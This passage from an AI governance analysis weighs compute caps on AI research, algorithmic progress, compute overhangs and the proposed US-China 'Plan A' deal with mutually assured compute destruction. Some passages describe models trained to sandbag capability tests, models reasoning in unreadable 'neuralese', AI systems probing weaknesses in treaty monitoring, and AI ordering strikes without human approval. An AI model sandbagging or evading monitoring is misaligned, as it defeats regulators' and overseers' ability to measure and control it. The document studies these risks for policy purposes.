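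The FLOP/s cap and the research budget look identical in the table, but under the FLOP/s cap the developer could double its research compute by raising the share of its compute that goes to research to 80% and utilisation to 50%. It could do this only once, whereas hardware and algorithmic improvements compound every year.

Under the share limit, research compute passes its pre-limit level after about two years, which makes this limit look worst. But a developer under the share limit still has a tenth of an uncapped developer's research compute after three years, the same fraction as at the start. The research budget becomes much tighter by the same comparison, falling from a tenth at the start to about a 360th after three years.

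A government has to decide what it wants the cap to achieve. If it wants to keep AI below some dangerous level of capability, it should compare the level of research under the cap with the level before it, and a share limit alone will fail quickly. If it wants more time for each step than the world would otherwise have had, the comparison with no cap is more relevant, and even a share limit helps.

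### Does a cap slow its own erosion?

The last two columns of the table assume that algorithms keep improving as fast as they would without a cap. All the estimates come from years when compute was growing fast. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If researchers need compute to find better algorithms, a cap should slow the algorithmic progress that erodes it.

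With the exponent of 0.7 used earlier, a tenfold cut in compute makes research about five times slower. Three years under the cap then bring as much algorithmic progress as 0.6 years did before. That progress multiplies the budget's effect by 3^0.6, or about 1.9, instead of 27.

This holds only if the cap covers everyone whose ideas the developer can use. If the government capped only one developer, and that developer borrowed as many of its methods as DeepSeek did, its models would gain new methods about 24% more slowly, so it would make 2.28 years' worth of progress in three years.

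| Who is capped | Effect of algorithms after 3 years, at 3x a year before the cap | At 6x a year before the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Cap has no effect on algorithmic progress | 27 | 216 |
| One developer, which borrows most of its methods | 12 | 59 |
| Every developer | 1.9 | 2.9 |

If the cap covers every developer, the research budget in the previous table leaves the example developer with between a fifth and a third of its old effective research compute after three years. If algorithmic progress did not slow, it would have 2.7 or 22 times as much as before. This difference is far larger than any difference between counting chips, megawatts or FLOP, so the number of developers the cap covers matters more for slowing the erosion than the unit it uses.

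The figures in the last row are probably too low for the near future, because the exponent is probably below 0.7 while people still do much of the research. Progress could speed up again under the same cap if feedback from AI researchers later became strong enough.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

A cap could also slow its own erosion by limiting the size of training runs. Some better algorithms save a lot of compute in large runs but very little in small ones. If most past progress was of this kind, it required bigger runs as well as better algorithms.

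Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small models with and without well-known innovations. Most of the refinements since 2017 reduced the compute needed by less than half. All the changes they tested, including the switch to the transformer, together cut compute by less than a factor of 10 at small scale. They estimated that other innovations in the literature added less than another factor of 10. The 2024 study had estimated the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at a factor of 22,000.

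The transformer helped explain the gap. The LSTM, the older design it replaced in language models, needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The transformer's advantage kept growing with scale, while the later refinements helped about equally at every size.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the larger training runs of 2023 and calculated a total gain of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the switch to the transformer and a better rule for dividing training compute between a larger model and more data. A developer limited to 10^16 FLOP per run might have gained only a factor of 20 from the whole decade of progress. They conclude that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

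A developer under a cap today would still benefit from a new design, to the extent that it works at the permitted scale, so the 88% figure doesn't mean a cap would remove that share of future progress. For example, a developer whose training budget stopped growing in 2017 could still have switched to the transformer and gained a factor of about 77, by one estimate for runs of that period. It would have missed only the further gains that came as others used the same design in larger runs.

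Finding the new design would be harder, because a method that helps only in large runs may look unimpressive, or even harmful, in the small experiments a cap allows.

The evidence for this percentage is also weaker than it may appear. Epoch AI points out that the experiments used at most about 10^18 FLOP, and less than 10^17 for the LSTM, so the estimates for large runs extend the trends by about five orders of magnitude. The earlier study looked for this kind of improvement in published results and judged it negligible. Gundlach and colleagues also did not test better training data or the later stages of training.

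Much of the recent progress may come from better data. Developers have moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered text and text written by other models. Epoch AI notes that models improved in the year before its essay even though training compute grew little, and it considers better data a more likely explanation than methods that depend on large scale. If so, developers under a cap could keep improving their models through better data, unless that also helps large training runs most.

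Cunningham and colleagues give a formula for the extreme case in which better algorithms eventually stop helping a developer with fixed training compute: C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. If a cap holds T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it further, even to 1,000, adds nothing. It seems unwise to rely on this assumption when planning a cap, because researchers could switch to methods suited to smaller runs.

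### Efficient training and fast research

Multiplying a research budget by 27 doesn't make research 27 times faster. The estimates measure how little compute a developer needs to match an existing model, but research has to produce something better than any existing model. New ideas also tend to get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

If the speed of research grew with effective compute raised to the power of 0.7, a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency would have made research over 1,000 times faster in 2023 than in 2012, before counting any of the new chips. But recent estimates that efficiency grows 6-fold or 10-fold a year, compared with 3-fold in the earlier period, suggest that the pace of these gains at most roughly doubled on a logarithmic scale.

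But AI systems did little of the research in those years. Once they do most of it, more efficient inference lets a developer run more AI researchers on the same chips. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes an estimate that algorithms have reduced the cost of running models at a given level of performance about threefold a year. If that continued under a cap, the developer could run about 27 times as many AI researchers after three years.

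How much this would add depends on how well extra researchers make up for scarce experiments. In the earlier formula for combining labour and experiments, with equal weights, 27 times as much labour multiplies research effort by 1.9 if the two are complements (σ = 0.5) and by 9.6 if they are substitutes (σ = 2). The increase would be larger if better algorithms also reduced the compute each experiment needs. The factor of 27 is a fair measure of what a capped developer could train, but probably an upper estimate of how much faster it could do research.

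### Rules for keeping a cap up to date

A government that expects its cap to erode can include a way to adjust it. It could lower the cap on a fixed schedule, let an authority decide the changes, set a target for growth, or tie the cap to measured capability.

A cap could fall on a fixed schedule. To offset algorithmic progress of 3x a year, it would have to fall by two thirds every year. The example developer's allowance of 6.2 × 10^26 research FLOP would shrink to 2.3 × 10^25 after three years. Developers could plan for the reductions, and no official would have to judge how fast algorithms were improving.

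The schedule relies on a guess that algorithms will improve 3x a year. If they actually improved 6x a year, effective research compute would still double annually and reach eight times its starting level after three years. If an industry-wide cap slowed progress from 3x to about 1.25x, as in the calculation above, the schedule would cut effective research compute to 7% of its starting level over the same period, a reduction the government might want but would not have decided on.

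A falling schedule suits a research budget better than it suits the other caps. A falling cap on chips would force developers to sell or switch off two thirds of their fleet every year. A limit on research's share of computation would also have to offset the growth of the fleet. Just to keep research computation constant while the fleet grew 3.3x a year, a 5% limit would have to fall to 0.14% in three years. If auditors then missed one chip in twenty, hidden research could use 36 times the legal amount of computation.

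An authority that reviews the cap can respond to a breakthrough that nobody foresaw when the cap became law. Miotti's treaty provides for yearly reviews, and MIRI's draft provides for emergency changes. But at a growth rate of 6x a year, effective compute grows sixfold between yearly reviews, and by 57% even between quarterly ones.

The authority would also depend on information from the companies it regulates, which would have a strong incentive to understate how fast they are progressing. AI Futures Project expects companies to pressure outside risk assessors, and warns that a hostile government could use the assessors' judgements against a company it disliked. It sees less danger of this with a compute limit that applies equally to everyone. Letting the authority set a different cap for each company would bring the danger back.

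Updating the cap's number may not be enough. In its 2025 essay on compute thresholds, Epoch AI argued that periodic updates would work if better pretraining algorithms were the only change. They probably won't work by themselves when developers keep finding new ways to turn compute into capability. Some gains need no further training. OpenAI's o3 model did much better on tests when it could use tools, and Anthropic's Claude Code makes a model more useful to programmers by connecting it to other software. The authority would need the power to change the unit the cap is measured in as well as the number.

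A cap could rise slowly instead of falling, for example by 0.2 orders of magnitude (about 58%) a year, or tenfold every five years. That seems strict compared with the growth in frontier training compute, which has been about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year.

If the target applies to physical computation, algorithmic progress would make effective compute grow faster than the target. It would grow 4.8x a year if algorithmic progress is 3x a year, and 9.5x if it is 6x. If the target applies to effective compute, physical computation has to fall by 47% a year with 3x progress and by 74% with 6x. The same number can therefore allow fast growth or require a steep cut, so the law would have to specify whether it applies to physical or effective compute.

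The second version also requires an official estimate of algorithmic progress, which depends on the older algorithm the government chooses for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues show this with modern transformers of one design, trained with increasing amounts of compute. Efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year when they are compared with the LSTM, but their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two, so developers would lobby for the comparison with the ordinary transformer.

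A government could instead measure what the models can do and adjust the cap to keep improvement at a chosen pace. It would not have to separate the effects of chips, algorithms and data. AI Futures Project suggests a combined score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, perhaps weighted towards the ability to automate AI research. Some of the tests would be secret, and auditors would have to test internal models as well as released ones.

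Measuring the growth in capability would show that the cap was too loose, but not by how much. Suppose a government wanted to halve recent growth, from 0.55 to 0.275 points a year on the scale of Ho and colleagues. Under their average estimates, training compute would have to shrink by about 12% a year. Under the figures for Llama 2, it could grow by 8% a year, but under those for Llama 3.1, it would have to shrink by 65% a year. These calculations assume that the cap doesn't slow algorithmic progress. The government would therefore have to change the cap, wait for new models and correct it again.

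Warnings from such a score could come quickly but would often be false. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, their method usually detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two or three months. When nothing had changed, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time. If each warning tightened the cap automatically, developers would often lose research compute when progress had not sped up.

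Companies would also try to influence the score. A developer could train a model to sandbag, or deliberately do badly, on tests of AI research. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this. They could train the model further on research tasks to bring out any hidden ability, and have AI systems search the company's research records for signs that it trained the model to sandbag.

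A developer can also slow the rise of its score without hiding anything, by postponing a model's completion until after an assessment or improving in areas the tests don't cover. A single score hides specialisation even when nobody intends it to. Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that used images. A company that concentrated on AI research might keep its overall score low while creating the danger the cap was meant to prevent.

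For a research budget, it seems best to start with a schedule and let an authority depart from it when measured capability moves well away from the target. Most of the adjustment would follow the schedule regardless of test results, so a developer would gain less by distorting the tests. It should be easier for the authority to tighten the cap than to loosen it, because a false alarm would set research back some months, while a missed acceleration could not be undone.

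## Unused compute and what happens when a cap ends

No cap is certain to last. A legislature can repeal it or let it expire, a court can strike it down, and a developer or a government can break it. The developer could then use all the chips and methods that had accumulated or improved while the cap held. The capability gain that becomes available at once is called a compute overhang.

### How an overhang builds up

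The research budget in the previous section allows the example developer 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP a year, a tenth of what it used for research before the cap. At 40% utilisation, that research would occupy 50,000 of the developer's million H100-equivalents.

The budget doesn't stop the developer from buying more chips for its customers. Epoch AI expected the capacity of both Anthropic and OpenAI to grow about fourfold in 2026. At that rate, the example developer would have 4 million H100-equivalents after one year, 16 million after two and 64 million after three, while research would still use only 50,000.

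If the cap then ended and the developer returned to an even split, research would get 32 million H100-equivalents without the developer having to build anything first. That is 640 times as much as under the cap and 64 times as much as before it. With the exponent of 0.7 used earlier, research would go about 18 times faster than before the cap, so a year's progress at the old pace would take about 20 days.

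The developer would have owned just as many chips after three years without a cap, but it would have used them at a different stage of its research. If AI systems were nearly ready to take over AI research when the cap began, the developer would go through that transition with 64 million H100-equivalents after three years under the cap, instead of about a million without it.

A cap on installed compute limits the stock of chips a developer can build up. If a government froze a developer's fleet at a million H100-equivalents, the developer would have no spare chips when the freeze ended and would have to buy and install more before it could expand.

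Algorithms would keep improving during the freeze, and the developer could use most of the improvements immediately. The only methods it couldn't use until the freeze ended would be those that need training runs too large for its existing chips. By then, chipmakers might also be selling much faster chips. Under a usage cap, methods that need larger runs would also accumulate, but the developer would already have the chips to run them.

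### When an overhang leads to fast progress

*Cruxes for overhang*, an AI Impacts essay from the time of GPT-4, gives two conditions under which a limit on training compute would cause faster progress later. First, the limit has to end suddenly, or developers have to find a way around it. Second, developers have to be able to catch up with where they would have been without the limit. If progress merely resumed at its old rate, the limit would only have caused a delay.

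After a cap ends, a developer could probably make up some of the progress it had missed, but not all of it. Developers learn from each training run how to do a bigger one, so a run of 10^28 FLOP would go better if they had done one of 10^27 a year earlier. A developer whose models had stopped improving would also have missed out on revenue, investment and recruits. A cap on research compute alone would do less damage of this kind than one that also restricted sales, so a developer could probably catch up more fully after it ended.

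*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* uses a six-month pause on large training runs to illustrate the problem. Chips and algorithms improve at their usual pace during the pause, and afterwards capabilities rise faster than they would have without it. If this catch-up happens when safety research is most useful, the pause leaves slightly less time for that research than no pause would.

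A five-year cap, however, might also slow hardware progress. Slower growth in capabilities could weaken demand for chips, and chipmakers improve their products partly through the experience and scale that come with large orders. If the example developer's fleet grew fourfold in the first year, threefold in the second and twofold in the third, it would reach 24 million H100-equivalents instead of 64 million. But AI companies are already short of compute, according to the same essay, so customers might use whatever compute research gave up. Nobody knows which effect would be stronger.

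A large overhang also makes a cap harder to enforce while it lasts. Reaching the forbidden level of capability gets cheaper, so more companies and countries can do it, and anyone who breaks the cap gains more. After three years of fourfold annual growth, 1% of the example developer's fleet would be 640,000 H100-equivalents, nearly 13 times its research allowance. An auditor who verified 99% of the chips could still miss more research than the company was doing before the cap.

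### The dispute over Plan A

Plan A, from AI Futures Project's July 2026 scenario *AI 2040*, is the most detailed proposal that accepts a growing overhang. The group offers it as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks) from 2030 to 2040.

The deal restrains software progress but lets the stock of chips keep growing, and developers improve their models mostly by training them with more compute. It therefore differs from a simple research budget, but it creates the same kind of overhang. Developers acquire far more chips than they had when the deal began, and only the deal stops them from using those chips for an intelligence explosion.

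Davidson compares these chips to dry tinder piled up inside a city while a fire waits at the gates. In his article for Forethought, he calculates how much faster an intelligence explosion would be if the deal collapsed. The plan's supplement has compute growing by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year from 2030 to 2033 and by 0.1 to 0.3 a year from 2034 to 2040. He uses 0.2 for the later years and counts one more year at the faster rate:

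- 2030 to 2033: 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 orders of magnitude, or about 100 times
- 2033 to 2040: 0.7 + (6 × 0.2) = 1.9 orders of magnitude, or about another 100 times

The exponent of 0.7 comes from an estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes the explosion five times faster. A hundredfold increase would therefore make it 5 × 5 = 25 times faster. By 2040 compute has grown by four factors of ten, which would make the explosion 5^4 = 625, or roughly 600, times faster.

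| Year of collapse | Compute (2030 = 1) | Speed of the explosion (2030 = 1) | Duration, if it would have taken a year in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 | 25 | 15 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 | 625 | 14 hours |

The result for 2040 is sensitive to the growth rate. At the two ends of the supplement's range, the explosion would be about 240 and 1,600 times faster. The result is just as sensitive to the effect of compute on speed, which Davidson assumes stays the same over four orders of magnitude. If each tenfold increase in compute made research only about three times faster, the explosion would be 10 times faster in 2033 and 100 times faster in 2040.

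The calculation also uses the whole world's compute, although rival countries would own the chips. According to Davidson, the United States' share would fall from 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040, while China's would rise from 8% to 20%. If the United States broke the deal alone and used all its chips, its research would go about 350 times faster than it could have gone in 2030. If China did the same, its research would go about 1,200 times faster, because it would have started with so little compute.

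Davidson's calculation leaves out some factors that would make things worse. The member countries would ban the published algorithms they judged too dangerous, and a country that broke the deal could start using all of them at once. More companies and countries would also have enough compute for a dangerously fast explosion, and each would have reason to fear that another would start one first.

How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without the deal. Davidson concedes that if an intelligence explosion were already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it a hundred times faster would add little risk. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an explosion, the extra chips could cause one.

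The review *Plan A by AI 2040* expects the danger to depend less on speed than on how well people understand how to control AI systems when the explosion starts, and this understanding should improve during the deal. People and AI systems could also choose to go more slowly than their chips allow. This is a fair objection to treating 625 as a measure of danger. But people need time to react if they are to use what they have learned, and 14 hours is very little time.

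### Why AI Futures Project wants compute to grow

One reason is that larger models may be easier to oversee. Today's models often work through a problem in ordinary language, which people can read. A developer that wanted more capability from the same chips might switch to "neuralese", in which a model reasons in strings of numbers that people can't read. With more chips, the developer could instead run a bigger model that still reasons in words. Davidson, who is otherwise critical of the plan, considers this a big advantage. He adds that, under any plan, developers will eventually have to learn to control models that use neuralese.

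The group's other main reason is that a secret project can copy algorithms but not chips. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and companies use about half of them for AI research. In a discussion with readers, AI Futures Project assumed that a hidden project would have about 500,000. If legal projects advance mostly by using more chips, the hidden project can't keep up.

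A reader asked why such a project would need more than ten years to finish what the leading companies were about a year from finishing. According to a comment on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute the leading laboratories had before the deal. With the exponent of 0.7, its research would be about 11 times slower, so a year's work would take about 11 years. But if leaked algorithms made each of its chips ten times as productive for research, the same work would take only about two years.

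Growth in compute also brings growth in the economy, which gives voters and governments a reason to keep the deal.

### Destroying the new data centres

AI Futures Project would address the overhang by making the new compute easy to destroy. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, acknowledged in an interview for Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that if the deal broke down, countries would race with 10 to 100 times as much compute as before. In that case, he wants the data centres built after the deal to be destroyed, so that everyone returns roughly to where they started.

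Under the plan, the United States would build nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build its own in Canada. The chips would need regular encrypted messages from the rival country to keep running. If China detected that the United States had broken the deal, it would stop sending the messages and destroy the American sites, and the United States could do the same to China. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that the sites would be in third countries so that a rival could destroy them without bloodshed or a world war.

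The group calls this Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had earlier proposed a similar form of deterrence, in which states sabotage any rival that tries to gain sole control of advanced AI.

Davidson doubts that countries would detect a violation quickly enough. After three days, a fifth of the explosion would have passed in his 2033 case, and in his 2040 case it would have been over for more than two days. The violator could also copy its models and algorithms elsewhere before losing its data centres, which would give it a head start in the next race. It might have millions of expert AI systems looking for weaknesses in the monitoring.

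Destroying the sites might also take too long. A country that planned to break the deal could disable the shutdown mechanism in its chips, disrupt the rival's armed forces and fly in troops to defend its data centres. A third AI power would make destruction harder still. If the United States could reach only some of Europe's data centres and China could reach only the others, neither could destroy all of Europe's compute alone.

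His biggest worry is that a government might be able to retaliate but decide not to. As in nuclear deterrence, the prospect of retaliation would discourage China from destroying American data centres, since it would lose its own. A strike wouldn't help China win the race either, because each country would keep some chips in storage, in proportion to what it had before the deal. If both sides' data centres were destroyed, China would have a tenth of America's compute instead of more than half.

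The rival would have to destroy chip factories and robots as well as data centres, because a violator that still had them could soon rebuild. By the late 2030s, those factories and robots would make up most of the economy. A president who hesitated for a few days could be too late. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the strike without human approval. That would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm could then destroy most of two economies.

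*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that radar can show that a country has launched missiles, whereas experts might disagree for some time about whether an intelligence explosion had begun. Countries could also use the threat for other purposes, and one that depended less on AI than its rival might start the mutual destruction on purpose because it would lose less. The plan has no procedure for settling disputes before they reach that stage, apart from bargaining between leaders. Kokotajlo replied that even this loose arrangement would be much better than no deal, and that he would welcome a better one.

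The safeguard may still deter some violations, because no government could be sure that its rival would hold back. But it becomes less credible as the overhang grows. Each year of growth leaves less time to respond and makes the response more expensive.

### Restricting chips instead of software

A government could do the opposite and restrict the supply of chips while letting algorithms advance. Davidson suggests banning the construction of new compute and chip factories, then raising capabilities slowly through better software. A reader of AI Futures Project's announcement proposed a similar "Plan A*" and guessed that it could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Another reader also wanted to destroy many existing chips, the factories and the machines that print the circuits, and estimated that rebuilding the industry would take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to revive a broken deal.

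These proposals assume that governments are better at controlling physical objects than ideas. The second reader imagined a company that publishes a paper about training data meant to make its chatbot more pleasant to use. The data also makes the model smarter, but regulators take months to notice, and by then other companies have copied it. The reader doubted that such regulators could slow progress by more than a factor of two. This is one person's guess, but it describes a real difficulty.

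The main objection is that a hidden project could use any algorithms that leaked, and would be less far behind if everyone else had fewer chips. In Plan A, the United States alone may have 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032, 10,000 times as many as the hidden project. If the world's supply had stayed at 200 million, the ratio would be 400 to one. If countries had dismantled their chips, a secret stock of 100,000 might be the largest in the world. AI Futures Project worries that the owners of that stock could then reach superintelligence while everyone else was still negotiating. The reader who proposed dismantling replied that spies would probably find such a project, and that most of its chips might wear out after about five years.

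Davidson thinks better security would help with leaks. Companies could also favour algorithms that work only with large amounts of compute, or design software that runs badly on other people's hardware. All of this would make stolen methods less useful to a small project, but it would also partly undo the plan's openness about research.

He isn't sure which approach is safer, but he would start by restricting chips because that choice is easier to reverse. If developers found they couldn't trust models that reason in neuralese, governments could allow more chips and go back to models that reason in words. This would take time but wouldn't require anyone to give anything up. If governments let compute grow first and then found they couldn't detect violations fast enough, they would have to destroy valuable data centres and factories, and the owners would fight it.

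This is a strong argument, but software has a similar problem. A government that can destroy chips still can't make researchers forget an algorithm. If developers spent ten years improving software on a fixed stock of chips, the first country to build more chips would have very efficient algorithms to run on them. Restricting the supply of chips therefore keeps more options open only if algorithms also advance slowly, as they might if every developer is short of compute for experiments.

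### Joining the two caps

A government could cap research compute and also limit how fast the fleet may grow, rather than freezing the fleet or letting it grow without limit. The next table shows the example developer after three years under its research budget, if half the fleet goes to research as soon as the budget ends. The figures leave out any improvement in algorithms.

| Growth of the fleet | Fleet after three years (H100-equivalents) | Increase in research compute when the budget ends | Time for a year's progress at the pace before the cap |
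|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 million | 10-fold | 12 months |
| One doubling a year | 8 million | 80-fold | 12 weeks |
| Fourfold a year, with longer lead times | 13 million | 130-fold | 8 weeks |
| Fourfold a year | 64 million | 640-fold | 20 days |

A ceiling of one doubling a year makes the overhang eight times smaller than it would be with fourfold growth. Research after the budget ends would be about four times slower, though still about four times faster than before the cap. Customers would lose much less than under a freeze. They would have nearly 8 million H100-equivalents, which is 16 times the starting number, compared with 128 times under uncapped growth.

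The third row covers the case where growth slows without a ceiling. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time a developer needs to plan and build. If this held for the example developer, its fleet would reach about 13 million H100-equivalents without a ceiling, and the ceiling would make little difference. But the industry's growth had not slowed this much by 2026, so a government would be unwise to rely on such a slowdown.

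The ceiling also reduces the damage from auditors' mistakes. Hidden research on 1% of a fleet of 8 million H100-equivalents would use 1.6 times the legal allowance, compared with almost 13 times for a fleet of 64 million.

A slower-growing fleet also makes it easier to end the cap gradually. AI Impacts recommends raising the ceiling slowly rather than removing it on a fixed date. Suppose the government let the research allowance quadruple each year after the third year. If the fleet kept doubling each year, the allowance would catch up with half the fleet after about six years. If the fleet kept quadrupling, the allowance would never catch up, and the developer's overhang would stay as large as ever. A smaller fleet also helps if a court strikes down the cap or someone breaks it, whereas a gradual ending doesn't.

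In *AI 2040*, countries would cap this kind of growth by issuing tradable permits, and the proceeds would fund a dividend for citizens, most of whom would no longer have jobs. Rodriguez and Cox report a cap of one doubling a year, but the passage quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040* limits the production of robots and compute to fourfold growth a year. The figures may refer to different periods or quantities. A doubling is 0.3 orders of magnitude, which is the top of the supplement's range for 2034 to 2040. Growth before 2034 is much faster, so most of the first hundredfold increase in Davidson's calculation would happen before a doubling limit applied.

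Permits let a government set the total and let buyers decide who needs the chips most. They would be expensive, at about $200,000 for a single robot in the scenario and probably more, according to the review. As with tradable research allowances, the richest developer could also buy enough permits to quadruple its fleet while the industry's total only doubled, unless each company had its own limit.

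Countries would also argue about how to share out the permits. If each country could double what it already had, the United States would keep its tenfold lead over China, and China would have little reason to accept that. A more even division would reduce the American lead and make Congress less likely to agree.

The dividend would make the ceiling popular with people who receive it, but it could also weaken the ceiling. Selling more permits might give the government more money to pay out, at least until the price fell too far, and voters who depended on the payments might press for faster growth in the number of permits. The law could reduce this pressure by fixing that number several years in advance.
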